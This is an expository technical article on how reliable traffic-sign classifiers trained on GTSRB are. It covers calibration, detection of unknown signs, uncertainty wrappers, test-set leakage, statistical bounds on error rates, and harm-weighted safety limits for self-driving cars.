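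Training on images with learned weather effects, as in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in the heaviest rain to 20.6% and raised accuracy to 62.8%. AugMix, which mixes several standard image alterations, had an accuracy of 29.7% and an ECE of 54.6%, which was worse than training on clear images alone. The team did not test temperature scaling.

A classifier can handle degraded images fairly well and still become badly calibrated on them. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test of pretrained networks for medical images, some networks ranked the classes well on degraded images, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 10 percentage points. A developer therefore needs to measure calibration separately for each image condition.

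### Signs and objects outside the 43 classes

A GTSRB classifier assigns one of its 43 classes to every image, even an unfamiliar foreign sign or an advertisement. Good calibration on the known classes does not show that its confidence is reliable on these out-of-scope inputs, for which every available answer is wrong.

A network can be highly confident even when a picture belongs to none of its classes. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty-estimation methods they tested on networks for handwritten digits gave high confidence to pictures that showed no digits. One reason is that softmax, which converts a network's raw scores to probabilities, uses only the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 10 and 4 give the top class the same probability as scores of 3 and −3, about 99.8%, even though the second pair may come from a picture that matches neither class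 well.

Other measures keep the information that softmax discards. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, describe several. One takes the highest raw score, and another, the energy score, combines all of them:

energy = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)]

A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The two pairs of scores above have energies of about −10 and −3, so this measure does distinguish them. A third option is to measure how far an image's features lie from those typical of each known class, without using the scores.

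Kirchheim and Ortmeier add logical rules, such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". Separate networks identify the colour and shape, and each broken rule changes the outlier score by a weight learned from ordinary images. This could catch a blue advertisement that the classifier calls a stop sign. It might also flag a Polish warning sign for its yellow background, even if the classifier named it correctly.

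Some unknown images are much easier to detect than others. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) reports results for GTSRB as AUROC, the probability that a random unknown image gets a higher outlier score than a random known one, so guessing gives 50%. A standard method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours scored 97.3% on handwritten digits, 86.2% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 60.5% on random noise. The paper's own method scored 99.9%, 91.5% and 77.0%.

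None of those images resembles a foreign sign, which has a familiar shape and colours and may differ only in its pictogram. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes a more realistic test with Chinese signs. Half of the classes served as known signs, 20% as examples of unknown signs during training, and 30% as unknown signs for testing. The test also included false detections that were not signs. Training the network to place images of the same class close together in feature space could work better than using its class scores, and adding the examples of unknown signs helped slightly.

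Unknown signs are even harder to detect when the network was trained on another country's signs. *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition* (2021) presents a network that tries to rebuild a clean reference picture of the sign and treats a poor reconstruction as evidence of an unknown class. The network detected unknown signs less well when it used estimated reference pictures instead of the official designs, and the drop was larger when it was trained on German signs and tested on Chinese ones.

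### Refusing to answer

The usual way to use any of these scores is to set a threshold and reject predictions with lower confidence. In the three-bin example, a threshold of 0.9 rejects 100 predictions, of which 44 are wrong and 56 are correct. The other 18 of the 62 mistakes are still accepted.

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, tested refusal on a varied collection of European signs, many in poor-quality images. They set thresholds to refuse about 1% or 10% of correct answers on ordinary validation images. The table shows their softmax confidence results as counts per 1,000 images.

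| Images | Threshold | Refused | Accepted | Mistakes among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0 | 1,000 | 190 |
| Ordinary | Loses 1% of correct answers | 110 | 890 | About 89 |
| Ordinary | Loses 10% of correct answers | 250 | 750 | About 22 |
| Degraded | None | 0 | 1,000 | 210 |
| Degraded | Loses 10% of correct answers | 300 | 700 | About 21 |

The stricter threshold removed almost nine in ten mistakes but left a quarter of the ordinary images without an answer. On degraded images, it rejected more, which kept mistakes among the accepted images about as rare. This is encouraging, but the degradation lowered accuracy by only two points, far less than heavy simulated rain did in the CURE-TSR tests. The network was also much less accurate than a typical GTSRB classifier, so there were more mistakes to catch.

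Weiss and Tonella compared 11 measures on these signs, using a score that combined the share of answers accepted with the accuracy of those answers. Plain softmax confidence had the best average rank. A confidence score is enough for deciding which answers to refuse if it ranks doubtful answers below safe ones. Temperature scaling often makes little difference to that decision because it changes the confidence values more than their order.

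Calibration matters when the developer wants to choose the threshold from the costs of mistakes and refusals. If a mistake costs E, a refusal costs R, and p is the chance that the answer is right, accepting the answer is better when (1 − p) × E < R, or

p > 1 − R/E

If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as a refusal to answer, the car should accept only answers with a confidence above 98%. This rule works only if 98% of the answers given with 98% confidence are right. After a refusal, the car also needs another source of information, such as a map, which a standalone classifier lacks.

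### Does pretraining help?

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, comparing networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with networks trained from scratch. They measured calibration error in nearly the same way as ECE and used softmax confidence to detect noise, textures, scenes and other unknown images.

| Dataset | Calibration error, scratch (%) | Calibration error, pretrained (%) | AUROC, scratch (%) | AUROC, pretrained (%) |
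|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 69.4 | 83.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 | 71.8 | 73.9 |

Pretraining more than halved the calibration error on all three datasets. It made detection of unknown images much better on CIFAR-100 but only slightly better on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on photographs of places improved calibration almost as much as pretraining on ImageNet.

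Shorter training may explain part of the benefit. The pretrained networks trained on the new images for 10 or 20 epochs, while the others trained for 100, which left more time for their confidence scores to become inflated. If so, a developer who fine-tunes for a long time could lose some of the gain. Temperature scaling might also remove much of the difference. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends it for comparisons between networks, because a difference in overall confidence can hide other differences in calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it further improved their pretrained Tiny ImageNet network, but the published comparison has no matching figure for the network trained from scratch.

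The bird classifier had an ECE of 9.2% before correction, so pretraining does not guarantee good calibration. For traffic signs, none of the studies of calibration and unknown inputs described here compares the same network with and without ImageNet weights. The CIFAR results make a benefit from pretraining plausible, but those networks classify animals, vehicles and other everyday objects, which are much closer to ImageNet's classes than traffic signs are.

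### A separate model that estimates the risk

An uncertainty wrapper works outside the classifier and estimates the chance of error from the quality of the input. The developer lists conditions that could cause mistakes, such as rain or a dirty lens, and a rain sensor or another network could measure them in the car (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022, *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*).

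A decision tree then sorts images into groups using a series of simple questions, such as whether the rain is heavy or the lens is dirty. Training selects questions that separate images the classifier usually gets right from those it often gets wrong. The developer then runs the classifier on a calibration set of new labelled images and counts the mistakes in each group.

The wrapper does not report the observed error rate, which could be low by luck. It reports an upper bound at a confidence level L that the developer chooses. For a group of n independent images without any mistakes, a standard bound u satisfies

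(1 − u)^n = 1 − L

With 200 correct answers on 200 images, the upper bound u on the true error rate is 3.4% at a confidence level of 99.9%. If the true error rate were higher, the probability of 200 correct answers in a row would be less than 0.1%. Lowering u below 1% would require nearly 700 images without a mistake.

The full design also includes a scope model, which estimates the chance that the classifier is being used outside its intended conditions. For instance, a wrapper for German signs could check the car's GPS position and raise this estimate when the car is outside Germany.

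### Nine simulated problems and ten frames

A car's camera usually captures a sign in many successive frames, so the car can combine several predictions. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built an uncertainty wrapper for this situation in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They used the 1,307 tracks in the GTSRB training set, because the test set does not contain image series, and assigned 522 to training, 392 to calibration and 392 to testing.

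The team simulated rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For calibration and testing, they made 28 versions of each track, using combinations drawn from 2.7 million realistic settings based on German weather records and street locations. Most conditions stayed the same throughout a track, but motion blur and artificial backlight could change from frame to frame. They took ten successive frames from each version, starting at a random point.

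The classifier was a convolutional network loosely based on the design by Arcos-García and colleagues. It misclassified 7.89% of single frames. Taking a majority vote over all frames so far, with the latest answer breaking ties, lowered the error rate to 5.57% on average over the ten steps and to 3.69% at the tenth.

The vote would have helped far more if mistakes in successive frames were independent. A majority vote over ten frames can fail only if at least five are wrong. With an independent 8% chance of error in each frame, that would happen about 0.06% of the time. The actual error rate after ten frames was about 60 times higher. Dirt on a sign or lens stays from frame to frame, so it can cause the same mistake repeatedly.

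The same dependence makes it hard to combine the estimated chances of error. Multiplying them turns two estimates of 10% into 1%, which is correct only for independent mistakes. The new wrapper instead gives its decision tree four facts about the series, along with the image conditions:

- the share of frames that agree with the vote
- the number of frames so far
- the number of different answers
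- the total certainty of the frames that agree

Groß and colleagues compared the methods by Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance of error and the outcome (1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer). A lower score is better. The last column shows the part of the score due to underestimating the chance of error.

| Answer | Estimated chance of error | Brier score | Overconfidence |
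|---|---|---|---|
| Latest frame | Wrapper for single frames | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Wrapper for single frames | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote | Product over all frames | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Highest of all frames | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Lowest of all frames | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote | New wrapper for series | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

The new wrapper had the best Brier score and no measurable overconfidence. Multiplying the estimates was by far the most overconfident method, while taking the highest estimate was safe but often far too cautious. Two of the four facts, the share of agreeing frames and their total certainty, accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

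The new wrapper gave 65.9% of cases its lowest bound, a chance of error of at most 0.72% at a confidence level of 99.9%. The single-frame wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to only about half as many cases. A car that accepted only the cases with the new wrapper's lowest bound would therefore have an answer about two thirds of the time, with up to about seven mistakes per 1,000 accepted answers.

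### What the bounds leave out

These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the calibration set. Snow was not among the nine problems, so the tree would put a snow-covered sign in one of its existing groups and give it that group's bound, even if that bound is misleading. The team also left out the scope model and tested only images within the intended scope, so the experiment does not show how the wrapper would handle foreign signs or advertisements.

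The 99.9% confidence level may be overstated. The standard formula assumes independent images, but the calibration images show only 392 physical signs. Each group needed at least 200 images, and a single sign can supply 280 (28 versions of each of ten frames). The paper mentions no correction for this.

A bound also describes the average risk in a group, so the group may still include a few signs that the classifier nearly always gets wrong. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) derives error bounds for the class probabilities of each input. These bounds are tighter where the classifier has seen many similar examples. However, they apply to a different type of classifier, not to a retrained convolutional network.

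The tree's sharp boundaries are a smaller problem. If the tree splits images at a distance of 15 metres, the estimate can jump between 14.9 and 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian detection. All of them softened the jumps, and averaging many trees looked the most promising. But the alternatives were slower and harder to interpret, and they improved some aspects of the estimates while making others worse.

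Agreement between frames can also mislead when the frames share a cause of error. A sticker that triggers a backdoor is visible in every frame, so all ten frames may produce the same wrong answer. The wrapper would count that agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

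## What does a test accuracy of 99% establish?

A classifier's mistakes often repeat from frame to frame, so ten test images of one sign provide much less evidence than single images of ten signs. A 99% score is therefore less precise than the number of test images suggests. It can also be too high if the classifier was trained on other pictures of the test signs.

### Frames of one sign on both sides of the split

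Stallkamp and colleagues split GTSRB at random but kept the 30 images of each sign together, because otherwise the sets "could not be considered stochastically independent". They put half of the data in a basic training set, a quarter in a validation set and a quarter in the test set. The published training set combines the first two. They also shuffled the test images so that nobody could work out a sign's class from neighbouring files.

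A developer who sets aside some of the training images for testing can easily undo this precaution by choosing them at random. If 30% are set aside, each test image has 29 others of the same sign, of which about 20 on average stay in the training set. The chance that none do is 0.3^29, less than one in a quadrillion. If a test image is neither first nor last in its track, the chance that the frame just before or just after it is in the training set is 91% (1 − 0.3²). The classifier can then get the test image right because the image resembles one it was trained on, with the same light, background and dirt.

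This is a form of leakage, and it is common outside road signs too. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines a well-known archive of time-series datasets and finds that 41 of its 128 test sets are not independent of the training data. In 17 of them, the test set contains exact copies of training examples. In the other 24, training and test recordings share a source, such as the same person. Whether a shared source matters depends on the task. If the task is to recognise a class in new subjects, each subject's recordings must be kept entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If the task is to re-identify a known subject, the test needs new recordings of that subject. A classifier for a car on unfamiliar roads therefore needs a test on new signs, but for a bus on a fixed route, new recordings of the signs along that route would be a fair test.

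Keeping all images from a track in the same set does not make the test signs fully independent of the training signs. The GTSRB split is based only on class and track, so two signs that the car passed seconds apart, in the same light, can end up in different sets. Motorway signs often stand in pairs, one on each side of the road, and the published procedure does not keep pairs together.

### A transfer study with a random split

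*Traffic Sign Classification Using Transfer Learning* (Lim, Ab. Nasir and colleagues, 2021) used 7,000 GTSRB images, 700 from each of 10 classes. The team computed features with pretrained VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks, leaving their weights unchanged, and trained new classifiers on these features. They split the images 70:30 with a "stratified" method, which normally means a random split that preserves the class proportions. The paper does not mention tracks, the series of images that each show one physical sign. Unless the team kept each track together without reporting it, nearly every test image had other images of the same physical sign in the training set.

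The best classifier scored 99.63% on the training images and 98.38% on the test images (34 mistakes in 2,100). Lim and colleagues conclude from such small gaps that their classifiers did not overfit. But if different frames of the same signs appeared in both sets, a classifier that had memorised individual signs would also do well on the test images, so a small gap would not rule out overfitting.

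Some of the results are consistent with leakage. Most of the frozen ImageNet networks discussed earlier scored between about 70% and 80% on the official GTSRB test images, although they had to choose among 43 classes instead of 10. The best classifier was also a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It scored 97.81% on VGG-16 features, compared with 84.81% for a small neural network. Decision trees can isolate small groups of similar training images, which helps when the test set contains more images of the same signs. However, a random forest with hand-designed features scored 96.14% in the 2011 competition, where the split was sound, so random forests can do well on traffic signs without leakage.

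Repeating the experiment with each track kept entirely in either the training set or the test set would settle the matter. It would also show whether combining the two networks helps, as the paper concludes. The combined features reached 98.38% accuracy and VGG-19 alone reached 98.00%, a difference of eight images, which could all show the same physical sign.

### Leakage in driving images

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured how much leakage can raise a score. They used Cirrus, a set of 6,285 road images in seven sequences from different places, and trained a detector on five of the sequences. They then copied a growing share of the 1,790 test images into the training set, each time removing the same number of other training images. They repeated every step ten times with different random choices. They did the same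 with KITTI, a popular driving dataset of 7,481 labelled images, using the first 5,231 in file order for training and the rest for testing. The table shows the average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of test images copied into training | Cirrus | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 0.852 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 0.856 |
| 20% | 0.701 | 0.866 |
| 50% | 0.760 | 0.889 |
| 100% | 0.835 | 0.921 |

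Copying a tenth of the test images into the training set raised the score by 22% on Cirrus but made almost no difference on KITTI. The team suspected that KITTI's training set already contained near-copies of test images, so they compared images by perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. In KITTI, 851 pairs of training and test images had identical codes. Cirrus had none. The result applies to this split of KITTI's labelled images, not to its official test set, whose labels are not public.

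Babu and colleagues propose a general rule from this. If copying the first 10% or the next 10% of the test images into the training set raises the score by less than 5%, the split probably leaks. *D-LeDe*, a later version of the study, calls the KITTI experiment an initial evaluation. The rule would not work on GTSRB because a classifier that scores 99% can improve by at most about 1%, so the rule would flag every split, including the official one. Perceptual hashes are not ideal either, because two different "stop" signs can look very similar in a tight crop. For GTSRB, the track numbers in the training set are a simpler and more reliable check.

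A leaky split inflates a network's score without necessarily making the network worse. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) compares a random split with one that keeps similar pictures together, using photographs of wheat fields. With the random split, a detector scored 80.0 on validation images and 61.5 on a separate test set. With the other split, it scored 70.0 and 62.5. The test scores differed by only one point, but the validation score overstated performance by 18.5 points with the random split and by 7.5 with the other.

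Carmakers make this mistake too. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker. All six who prepared data or built and tested models had encountered leakage, in university, private or company projects. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another had found recordings of the same place made while driving in opposite directions. The engineers who had encountered leakage at work said they had caught it in feasibility studies or pilots, well before production.

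They advised splitting the data by sequence, time and place, and keeping a fixed evaluation set from locations not used in training. Some also use a pretrained network such as CLIP to search for nearly identical images. Several treat an unexpectedly good score as a warning, especially in conditions where they have little training data.

### Ten reruns of a Belgian classifier

Lin, Li and colleagues retrained Inception-v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise 62 classes of Belgian traffic signs. Their best test accuracy was 99.18%. They trained the network ten times at each of eight learning rates and concluded from the small spread in results that the method had "excellent reliability and repeatability". The table shows the test accuracy at five of those rates.

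| Learning rate | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.88 | 97.95 | 98.07 |
| 0.03 | 98.29 | 98.35 | 98.39 |
| 0.045 | 98.68 | 98.77 | 98.90 |
| 0.05 | 98.95 | 99.06 | 99.18 |
| 0.06 | 98.46 | 98.60 | 98.79 |

The reruns show that the result is repeatable. At a rate of 0.05, the standard deviation was only 0.07 points, so a developer who follows the same recipe on the same data should get about the same score. But every rerun used the same test images, so if these were too easy or too similar to the training images, all ten scores would be too high by about the same amount. Reliability on the road also depends on how the network handles new signs, weather and cameras, and the reruns did not vary any of these.

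Even for similar Belgian signs, the spread between reruns understates the uncertainty in the accuracy. If the 4,575 test images were independent, an accuracy of 99.06% would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points from the choice of test images, twice the standard deviation between reruns. The standard error would be larger if several images show the same sign.

The 99.18% is also the highest of 80 results. On average, the best of ten normally distributed scores is about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, which would put it at 99.17% here. The mean of 99.06% is therefore a better estimate of what the recipe achieves, though the paper's abstract gives 99.09%. Even the mean may be slightly too high, because the team appears to have picked the best learning rate by its test accuracy.

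### Where did the Belgian test images come from?

According to the paper, the original database had 4,575 training images. The team enlarged it by randomly rotating, scaling and shifting these images, and reports ending up with 10,775 training images and 4,575 test images. The paper does not explain where the test images came from. There are as many of them as there were original training images, whereas the Belgian test set that Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes used had 2,520 images.

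The new training set also has 6,200 more images than the original, exactly 100 for each of the 62 classes, so the team may have kept the 4,575 originals and added 100 altered images per class. If the test images were those originals, the network was tested on pictures it had trained on, and the 99.18% accuracy would be weak evidence of how well it classifies new signs.

There are innocent explanations, such as that the team may have enlarged the official test set as well, or that the paper may repeat the number 4,575 by mistake. The score doesn't settle the question, because the plain network that Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes trained from scratch reached 99.30% on Belgian signs. A list of the test files or a new run with the official test images would settle it.

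The validation scores are open to a similar doubt. Lin and colleagues picked 10% of the training samples at random for validation. If they did this after enlarging the database, altered copies of the same photograph could be in both the training and validation sets, which would raise the validation accuracy. Lin and colleagues report higher validation accuracy for the enlarged database than for the original, and present this as a benefit of augmentation.

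### Counting signs instead of images

Even without leakage, GTSRB's 12,630 test images show only about 421 physical signs, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be if every image showed a different sign.

Count a sign as misread if the classifier gets any of its images wrong, and let p be the share of all such signs on the road that it would misread. The bound that uncertainty wrappers use for groups without mistakes applies here too. For n independent signs and a confidence level of 95%, it satisfies

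(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. A simpler version follows from taking logarithms of both sides:

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and addresses it to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death.

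With 421 signs and no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/421, or 0.7%. If all 12,630 images were independent, it would be about 3/12,630, or 0.02%. A developer who counts images instead of signs could therefore report a bound 30 times too low.

A classifier that scores 99% on GTSRB misreads about 126 test images. If the images were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that its true accuracy was above about 98.8%. At the other extreme, the errors might be all the images of just four signs, and that lower bound would then fall to about 97.8%. A score of 99% on GTSRB therefore does not establish a true accuracy of 99%, even for similar German signs in daylight.

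To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test the network on about 3,000 different signs (3/0.001) without a single mistake. Extra pictures of the same signs would not count toward that number. If the network misread one sign, the number needed would rise to about 4,700. GTSRB has just over 1,700 signs in total, including those in the training images.

### How strongly do the mistakes cluster?

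The truth normally lies between the two extremes. Statisticians describe it with an effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give equally precise results:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of images, m is the number per sign, and r is the correlation between mistakes on images of the same sign. If r is 0, a mistake on one image doesn't make a mistake on another image of the same sign more likely. If r is 1, the classifier gets all images of a sign right or all of them wrong. The denominator is the design effect. With r = 0.3, it is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 12,630 test images provide as much information as about 1,300 independent ones.

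| Correlation r | Effective size | Standard error at 99% accuracy (points) | Upper bound after no mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,630 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 3,238 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 1,302 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 815 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 421 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

A classifier with no mistakes provides no data for estimating r, so the last row is the safe choice for the upper bound.

Mistakes can cluster strongly, as they did for the committee that won the 2011 competition. More than 15% of its roughly 68 mistakes were on the over-exposed right-of-way sign. If the 68 mistakes had been scattered at random over 421 signs, the chance of any sign receiving four or more would have been about 1%. The right-of-way sign received at least 11, and possibly 15, since the committee misread half of that sign's 30 images.

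That sign alone is enough for a rough lower estimate of r. Let e be the share of all images that the committee misread, and let q be the chance that it misread both of two randomly chosen images of the same sign. Then

r = (q − e²) / (e × (1 − e))

Even if the committee misread no other sign more than once, 11 mistakes on this sign would give an r of about 0.05 and an effective size of roughly 5,100, while 15 mistakes would give about 0.10 and roughly 3,200. The true effective size is probably lower, because the committee likely misread other difficult signs several times each.

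This clustering also weakens the evidence that the committee outperformed the best human volunteer. The reported p-value of 0.014 comes from McNemar's test, which compares the number of images that only the committee got wrong with the number that only the person got wrong, and assumes that the images are independent. If clustering doubled the variance of the difference, the p-value would be about 0.08, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. A fairer test would resample whole signs, which requires knowing which test images show the same sign.

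Clustering matters more when a tester divides the images into smaller groups. Stallkamp and colleagues found that the algorithms did worse on the largest crops than on medium-sized ones. Motion blur may explain some of this, but they also note that few images are this large, so one misread track strongly affects the result.

### Accuracy for each class

A classifier can also score highly overall while getting every image of one class wrong. GTSRB's rarest classes have as few as nine signs in the full dataset, so the test set contains only two or three of each. Two signs account for 60 images, or 0.48% of the test set. A classifier that misread all 60 and made no other mistakes would still score 99.5%, and one that misread every image in two such classes would score 99.0%.

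The standard remedy is to calculate results for each class and then average them with equal weights. Recall is the share of a class's images that the classifier labels correctly, and precision is the share of the images given that label that really belong to the class. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) uses it as the main measure on GTSRB because the test classes differ greatly in size. If a classifier always misreads one of the 43 classes, average recall falls by 2.3 points and macro F1 by at least as much, while overall accuracy may fall by less than half a point.

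In the results from Lim's team, recall on the test images was 100% for six of the ten classes but 94% for the 50 and 60 speed limits, which account for about 25 of the 34 mistakes. The accompanying text names only the 80 and 60 signs as imperfect, although recall for 80 was 99%. A reader who relied on the text or on the 98.38% average would miss the problem with the 50 sign.

In the 2011 competition, the second-best algorithm scored 98.31% overall but 94.44% on signs that end a restriction. The random forest scored 96.14% overall and 87.50% on these signs. These gaps are large, but the percentages published for this group are consistent with a total of 360 images, or only 12 physical signs at 30 images each. In that case, 94.44% would mean 20 misclassified images, which could all show the same sign.

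A paper should therefore report the number of test signs in each class beside the accuracy. The rule of three is too rough for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. If the classifier makes no mistakes on a class with two test signs, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for that class is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%. With three signs, the bound is 63%. A perfect score on a rare GTSRB class is therefore almost no evidence that the classifier recognises that class reliably. Macro averages are also less certain than they look, because they give these poorly tested classes the same weight as common ones.

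### Mistakes in the labels

A test score also depends on correct labels. If a share w of the labels is wrong, the measured accuracy can differ from the true accuracy by up to w in either direction. A correct answer counts as a mistake when the label is wrong, and a wrong answer counts as correct when it matches a wrong label.

The GTSRB annotators worked from the original camera images, which show much more than the crops. Stallkamp and colleagues traced two of the committee's mistakes to inaccurate annotation, but in both cases the class was correct and the crop was off-centre. Two images make little difference to a classifier with 68 mistakes, but they would matter more for one that scores 99.9%, since they could be two of its 13 or so mistakes.

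The highest scores also suggest that few test labels are wrong. If a whole track of 30 test images had the wrong label, a classifier that recognised the sign in all of them could score at most 99.76%. The ConvNeXt network that Sielemann and colleagues trained scored 99.9%, so the test set probably contains no such track, unless the network learned the same error from mislabelled training signs. Individual images could still be mislabelled, and a tester can look for them by inspecting every image for which several accurate classifiers agree on a class other than the labelled one.

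## What should be shown before it is used on its own?

A high GTSRB score is evidence that a classifier can read German signs photographed in daylight. Before a car acts on the classifier's answers without another check, the developer also needs evidence about how it performs on the roads the car will use, which of its mistakes could injure someone, and how it runs with the car's own camera and processor. The steps below combine the findings so far with checks that regulators and independent testers apply to whole cars. If the classifier fails any step, the developer has to improve it or narrow its use.

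| Step | Evidence needed before moving on |
|---|---|
| Define the use | Countries, road types, sign classes, speeds, light and weather, and what the car does with each answer |
| Rank the mistakes | A harm score for each pair of true sign and reported sign |
| Set limits | A maximum rate for each harmful mistake, and for refusals |
| Test on new signs | Error rates shown to be below the limits, on signs, places and conditions absent from training |
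| Test unknown inputs | The share of unfamiliar signs and other objects that the classifier refuses to name |
| Test the hardware | The same results from the final camera, software and processor, at driving speed |
| Run without control | Records from ordinary roads on which the answers had no effect on the car |
| Monitor and retest | Errors found in use, and a repeat of the tests after each retraining |

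Two international standards cover this kind of work in general terms, but neither sets a pass mark for reading traffic signs. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a working camera system misreading a sign in low sun. Manufacturers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures, decide how much risk is acceptable, test known situations and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this to AI components, including their training data and monitoring after release.

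### Stating where and when it will be used

The European rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) are a useful model for such a statement. ISA determines the current speed limit and, if the driver exceeds it, gives a warning or reduces the power. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lists the conditions in which the system has to recognise a sign. The sign must follow national standards for design, size and position, have no significant damage, and be free of leaves, snow and dirt. The camera must have a clear view of it for at least one second. The requirement applies by day and night, but not in direct blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow.

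These exclusions are reasonable for a system that assists a driver, because the regulation makes the driver responsible for obeying the limit at all times. A car that relies on a standalone classifier will still encounter snow-covered signs, possibly with nobody watching the road. The developer has to show either that the classifier works in such conditions or that the car can detect them and stop using the classifier.

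The statement also has to name the country. Under the European rules, an ISA system that needs this information can detect the country itself or let the driver select it. A classifier that sees only a cropped sign can do neither, so the country has to come from outside the classifier.

### 30 read as 80, and 80 read as 30

Suppose a car misclassifies a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h and speeds up to 80. With a reaction time of one second and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 53 metres from 80 km/h. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in time, but one travelling at 80 km/h hits the child at full speed because it covers 22 metres before it starts braking.

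The opposite mistake makes a car slow to 30 km/h on an 80 km/h road. The European rules limit the deceleration from ISA speed control to 3 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car takes about 4.6 seconds to slow down. A driver following two seconds behind would hit it after about 5.5 seconds if they did nothing. That is usually enough time to react, but it may not be on ice or if the driver is looking at a phone. The mistake is dangerous, but under these assumptions less so than accelerating to 80 km/h past a school.

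A developer can express this in a harm score, s, for each pair of true sign i and reported sign j. The expected harm per sign is then

harm = Σ_i Σ_j f_i × P(j | i) × s_ij

where f_i is how often the car meets sign i and P(j | i) is the chance that the classifier reports j when it sees i. Correct answers have a score of zero.

For example, misreading a 30 sign as 80 might be given a harm score of 10, and misreading an 80 sign as 30 a score of 3. Two classifiers each misread 20 signs in a test set of 2,000, which has equal numbers of 30 and 80 signs. Classifier A misreads four 30s as 80 and sixteen 80s as 30, for a total harm of 88. Classifier B misreads sixteen 30s as 80 and four 80s as 30, for a total of 172. Both are 99% accurate, but B's errors are about twice as harmful.

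The same scores can change which answer the car should act on. If the classifier gives 80 a probability of 0.7 and 30 a probability of 0.3, acting on 80 has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while acting on 30 has an expected harm of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The car should therefore act on 30, although 80 is more likely. It should accept 80 only when its probability is above 10/13, or about 77%, assuming the probabilities are well calibrated.

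Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, rated the severity of every possible confusion between the 43 GTSRB classes. Level 0 mistakes pose no safety risk, level 1 mistakes have minor effects and are unlikely to cause an accident, and level 2 mistakes may cause a serious accident. The three levels are scored 0, 1 and 10. The risk score is the sum of each level's score multiplied by the share of test images with mistakes at that level, and the safety score is 1 / (1 + risk). A network with 17 level 2 mistakes and 27 level 1 mistakes on 6,315 images has a risk of 197/6,315, or 0.031, and a safety score of 97.0%.

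Three levels are easy to work with but too coarse to capture the difference in the example above. Reading 60 as 120 and reading 120 as 60 are both level 2, and the full list appears to treat 30 and 80 the same way. Some of the assigned levels are also hard to defend. Reading a stop sign as a general danger warning is level 0 and adds nothing to the risk score, although a car that made this mistake might drive through the junction without stopping. Severity depends on how the car uses the classification, so a developer cannot simply copy someone else's list.

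### Setting the limits

Even a small error rate can produce many mistakes across a fleet. If 100,000 cars each pass 500 signs showing a speed limit of 30 in a year, they must read 50 million signs. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean 50,000 mistakes. To keep uncorrected mistakes to 50 a year, a manufacturer would need a rate of one in a million.

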